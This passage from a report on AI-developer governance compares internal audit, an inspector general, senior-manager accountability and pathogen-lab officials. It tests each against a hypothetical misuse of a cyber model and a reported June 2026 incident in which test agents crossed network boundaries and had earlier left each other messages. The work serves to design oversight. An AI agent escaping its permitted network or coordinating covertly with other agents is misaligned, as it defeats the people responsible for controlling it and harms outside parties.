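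Gomez and colleagues favour an audit chief on the developer's staff who brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material can stay with her while the specialists work from checked answers. This limits leaks but also what the specialists can verify. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) quotes a harsh description of evaluations confined to what a developer chooses to show as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". For a restricted model, the audit chief therefore needs at least one person on her staff who can read the raw logs.

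Auditors cannot stop a training run or a test. They report the problem to the board, which can press managers to act or replace them. This limit makes sense because an auditor who halted and restarted runs would later have to judge her own decisions. After a breach, the board can ask for an unscheduled review, which Gomez and colleagues expect to take six to eight weeks. It can also ask for repeated audits to check that the remedy still works.

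In the hypothetical case of the engineer who points an unsafeguarded cyber model at a supplier's network, audit would have been most useful before she started. Auditors could have found that the test machines could reach the open internet, if the audit plan had included those machines. The security department would probably have been the first to see the intrusion once it began, and the executive in charge of research would have answered for it to the board.

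An audit would have been too slow to respond to OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026, when on-call staff advised letting a test continue. A six-week review started that day would have ended on 8 August, four weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began. If the board had ordered one on 26 May, when agents had already begun leaving each other messages, it could have ended on 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed its cyber tests, perhaps just in time to delay them.

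The responders' advice in June also illustrates a weakness in the second line. Schuett cites critics who argue that second-line staff often lack the expertise or independence to challenge the first line, and may not realise that they see only what the first line shows them. OpenAI's responders did not know what another team had observed in May. Another criticism is that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A written division of duties reduces this risk only if it also specifies who decides when the lines disagree.

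### Whether audit works

The three lines of defence model is widely used. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 audit chiefs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88% overall and 96% for financial institutions. But Schuett, who collected these figures, found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), an earlier version of his audit paper, cites a survey in which 86% of 51 respondents agreed that leading AI laboratories should have an audit team. This expert support is no substitute for a study of whether the model works, and none of the respondents could have seen an audit team working at these laboratories for long.

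The evidence for internal audit by itself is slightly better. Schuett describes a study that drew on a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited and unaudited units within the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk. This comparison removes some differences between companies, but managers who have just passed an audit may perceive less risk even if the risk hasn't fallen.

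A trial at Anthropic gives more direct evidence on whether an independent inspector would find faults at an AI developer. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The tester was an outsider and the trial had no comparison group, but the result suggests that even a small audit staff could find something worth fixing.

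The most serious objection to internal audit is that auditors may depend on the people they audit. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence an officially independent audit department. They may control promotions in the department or be colleagues who eat lunch with its staff. He recommends also using outside auditors, but they have a similar problem if the company chooses and pays them.

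Schuett suggests that evidence on the three lines is scarce partly because nobody can run randomised trials on how organisations manage themselves, but economists have run one on how companies hire auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, for two years. Normally, each plant chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

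The experiment changed the auditors' assignment, payment and rechecking together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging the controls on an AI model. Still, the experiment is the strongest evidence here that an auditor's independence affects both the auditor's findings and the company's behaviour. A developer's board could copy all three changes by choosing the outside auditors itself, paying them from a budget that management does not control, and having a second firm repeat a sample of their tests.

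### A company inspector general

An inspector general investigates on her own initiative, whereas internal auditors mostly follow a plan that the board has approved. The US Inspector General Act of 1978 lets federal inspectors general see their agency's records, issue subpoenas and receive reports from whistleblowers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests a special inspector general for an advanced AI project run by the government. Ordinary inspectors general probably lack the technical knowledge, so its precedents are the special offices that oversaw reconstruction in Afghanistan and the bank rescue programme after the 2008 financial crisis.

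No AI developer appears to have such an office, and her proposal doesn't cover private companies. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) supplies part of what a company version would need. When he wrote, OpenAI's leadership appointed the members of its Safety Advisory Group, and the board relied on those members' information to check that leadership. He proposed that the board ratify appointments to the group and to OpenAI's preparedness team, that members be protected against removal, and that their funding not depend on the company's growth.

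These ideas can be combined in the office of an inspector general. A committee of independent directors appoints her for a fixed term and can dismiss her only for a stated cause. She has access to every team, including sensitive ones, and may read their logs, approvals and messages. A company cannot give her subpoena power, but it can make answering her questions a condition of employment. After a breach, she investigates everyone involved and sends her findings to the committee, which decides on the consequences.

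Federal inspectors general investigate and recommend but do not run programmes, and a company version should probably have the same limit. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving the power to stop work to other people. Any member of the technical staff who fears an imminent and extreme risk could request a halt, and one designated person would carry it out. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the project's board would have to accept a safety case before work resumed.

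The inspector general would suit the engineer's case well because she could examine the employee and the model together. She could ask the manager why the test machines were online, and find out whether the head of testing had discouraged anyone from checking. Auditors could do much of this too, but they would be more likely to start with the control that failed than with the people who let it fail.

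An investigator who has the right to go everywhere still needs to know where to look. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes a small example from her work as an AI auditor. A university's chatbot, meant for general questions, had been opening students' personal records. Engineers noticed this in the access logs and fixed it, but they made no official record because no rule required one and nobody had the job of tracking such events. August learned of it only because the university had hired her.

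OpenAI's inspector general could have missed the May sighting for the same reason. Without a compulsory log of near misses, which are failures caught before they do harm, she would have depended on someone remembering to call her. A log would have recorded that sighting alongside the June alert, and she could then have asked for a halt, as any employee could.

A leader who dislikes the inspector general's questions may also remove her. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 federal inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials who had sued. A company's inspector general would not have even this statutory protection, only a contract and the directors' support. The contract should therefore entitle her to pay for the rest of her term if the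 directors dismiss her without good cause, and require them to send their reasons to the foundation or trust above the board. Neither step would guarantee her job, but each would make it harder to dismiss her quietly.

### The British rules for senior bankers

Britain introduced the Senior Managers Regime for banks in March 2016, after regulators had struggled to hold individual executives responsible for failures in the financial crisis. A bank chooses its senior managers, but regulators must approve each one. Every application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business the manager answers for. The bank also keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. The bank can dismiss a senior manager under the usual employment rules, and regulators can fine the manager or ban them from the industry.

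A senior manager differs from an auditor or inspector because she answers for work that she runs. The regime gives her no special power to inspect other teams or stop work, so whether she can do either depends on her job. When the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can act against her if she was responsible for the activity and failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. The regulators have to prove this, although Parliament had originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably.

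In 2018 the regulators used these rules to fine Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, a total of £642,430 for trying to discover who wrote an anonymous letter raising concerns about a person he had recruited. He kept his job. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked many customers out of their accounts in 2018. He had not made sure that the bank had enough evidence that its supplier was ready. An AI developer's officer could make much the same mistake by accepting a testing contractor's word that its machines were isolated.

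No AI developer operates under a regime like this, and a company that copied it would have no regulator to enforce it. In the nearest proposal for AI developers, which is more limited, Charnock and colleagues suggest that each developer make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing embedded evaluators' findings and overseeing the company's response. Evaluators could take serious or unresolved problems to the board or another oversight body, and the company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt. The senior employee would be accountable for how the company handled a problem once it was found, but not necessarily for having allowed it.

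In the engineer's case, the statement of the executive in charge of testing would cover unsafeguarded models. A board committee acting in the regulator's place would ask whether the executive had required anyone to confirm that the test machines were isolated, and whether she had read the answer. If she had done both and the engineer had secretly reconnected the machines, the executive might have a good defence, but the engineer would still be accountable for what she did.

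Before 27 June, the map should have settled whether the head of research or the head of incident response had the final say over the test. Either executive would then have had a personal reason to make sure such an alert reached her. The regime would not have helped the on-call staff interpret the alert, and it would have imposed penalties only after the damage was done.

The evidence that the regime improves behaviour is favourable but weak. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, surveyed firms for a 2020 evaluation, and about 95% said the rules were having a positive effect on individual behaviour. However, the firms were answering their regulator, and the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime. In July 2025 the British government proposed reducing the regime's administrative burden, which suggests ministers thought at least some of the paperwork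 was not worth the effort.

### Scapegoats and silence

A named officer may become a scapegoat. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million over the migration, and Abarca appears to be the only executive they fined, although the chief executive and the board had also been involved. A developer could even create the post to have someone to dismiss after an incident.

The best protection is to limit blame to what the officer had the power to prevent, as American courts do for responsible corporate officers. She should also have the right to put a warning on record when she lacks staff or authority. If she asks for money to isolate the test machines and the chief executive refuses, he becomes accountable for the consequences. The committee should look at these records before deciding what to do about her. The company should not be able to close a case by dismissing one person without fixing the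 control that failed.

Blame can also make people hide their mistakes. Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of eight hospital nursing units found more recorded medication errors in units with better-rated managers. Interviews suggested that nurses in those units were more willing to report errors. Eight units are too few to establish a general rule, but the study gives a reason not to judge a safety programme by how few incidents it records. A developer that cuts bonuses after every reported escape may soon receive fewer reports without any drop in the number of escapes.

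American aviation offers a workable compromise. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate them. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not fine her or suspend her licence. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots the agency has found in violation within the previous five years. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which shows that people are willing to use the system but not how many accidents it has prevented.

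A developer would need a much shorter deadline, because an agent can do a lot of damage in ten days. The developer could promise that employees will not lose their jobs or pay for an honest mistake if they report it within 24 hours of noticing it. It could still suspend their access while it investigated. The promise would not cover deliberate misuse, false reports or attempts to hide evidence.

Under this rule, an on-call responder who had second thoughts on 28 June could have said so safely, and OpenAI would have had almost two weeks to reconsider. The engineer in the hypothetical case would have no such protection, because she attacked a real network on purpose. A company might still treat her less severely if she reported the second intrusion at once, since the customer would have more time to change its passwords. The officer above her needs a similar incentive, so an incident the officer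 reports promptly should count much less against her than one the committee hears about from someone else.

### The official responsible for dangerous pathogens

The oversight bodies that Stix and colleagues propose for AI developers draw partly on the select-agent rules, which cover American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Each laboratory must register with the federal government and choose a responsible official, whom the government approves after a security check. The laboratory can replace this official, but the government must also approve the successor.

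The official has to be physically present at the laboratory, know the rules and have the authority to act on its behalf. She must make sure somebody inspects every registered space each year and corrects any faults. She also gives staff the number of a government hotline for anonymous reports. The laboratory may name alternates to act in her absence. The rules do not explicitly give her the power to halt an experiment, but her authority to act for the laboratory should include it. The government can suspend or revoke the registration, which stops the work even if the laboratory's managers object.

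The most useful rule for AI covers what happens after a release. If a biological agent gets past the primary barriers of the containment area, the laboratory must notify the government immediately and send a written report within seven days, even if nobody is ill. Federal law allows civil penalties against individuals as well as laboratories, and serious violations can be crimes.

A developer could apply the same pattern by treating each restricted model as a registered agent and its permitted network as the containment area. August proposes that developers register frontier models before deployment and let independent auditors into their testing environments. The pathogen rules would require earlier registration, because a laboratory has to register before it may hold the agent. For a new model, the equivalent would probably be to register at the start of training, before anyone knows exactly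 what the model can do.

With such a rule, the hypothetical engineer would have needed personal approval before using the unsafeguarded model, though she would probably have received it. The responsible official would have had to report the intrusion as soon as anyone discovered it. On 27 June, the agents' movement through OpenAI's network would probably have counted as crossing a barrier, whatever the purpose of the test. The responders would have had to tell the responsible official, who would have had to tell a regulator that day. OpenAI might still have continued the test, but two more people would have had to accept its reasons.

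Having an official doesn't guarantee that anyone will report an incident. In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, from a select agent. The university had every post the rules required, but it did not tell the government until April 2007, after an outside watchdog group had asked for its records. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspended the university's select-agent research in June 2007, and the university later paid $1 million, a penalty large enough for other universities to notice.

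National figures are also difficult to interpret. From 2004 to 2010 the CDC received 727 reports of possible thefts, losses and releases. It confirmed no thefts and counted 11 laboratory infections. Because the laboratories reported these events themselves, the figures show that many officials reported minor events, but not how many others did not report them. They also do not show how many infections would have occurred without the rules.

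### The two cases compared

The table assumes that each model worked as designed. The inspector general model includes the near-miss log and every technical employee's right to request a halt.

| Model | Case | Who would have known | Who could have acted | Who would have answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines and internal audit | Engineer | Security staff first; auditors during a later review | Her manager or security staff, by ending her access | The executive in charge of research, to the board |
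| Three lines and internal audit | 27 June | On-call responders; auditors weeks later | Whoever had authority over the test | The executive in charge of research for the test; the chief risk officer for the escalation process |
| Inspector general | Engineer | The inspector general, once the log or a colleague alerted her | Her manager, security staff or any technical employee requesting a halt | Everyone found responsible, to the board committee |
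| Inspector general | 27 June | The inspector general, from the May and June entries | Any technical employee requesting a halt | Whoever let the test continue, to the board committee |
| Senior manager | Engineer | The executive in charge of testing, if she had set up proper reporting | The same executive | The same executive, to a regulator or a committee in its place |
| Senior manager | 27 June | The executives in charge of research and incident response, if staff escalated | Whichever of them the map put in charge of the test | Each executive for her own area |
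| Pathogen official | Engineer | The responsible official, then the regulator | The responsible official, or the regulator by suspending the registration | The company, and the official if she failed in her duties |
| Pathogen official | 27 June | The responsible official and the regulator on the same day | Either of them | The company, and the official if she failed in her duties |

In every version of 27 June, on-call staff see the alert first. Under the pathogen rules, however, they would have to report the event once an agent had crossed a barrier. A developer could adopt that duty without waiting for a regulator by requiring staff to notify an independent director immediately. Some of the calls would be unnecessary, and the director would need technical advice to tell which ones mattered.

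A company could combine several of these models, but one person should not hold all the posts. For example, an official who can stop a test should not also audit the decision to restart it. Small developers may not be able to afford a separate department for each job. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the British bank Monzo, which began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018, then shared the work with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. A small AI company could start similarly, with a responsible official, a deputy for nights and holidays, and an outside auditor whom only the board can dismiss.
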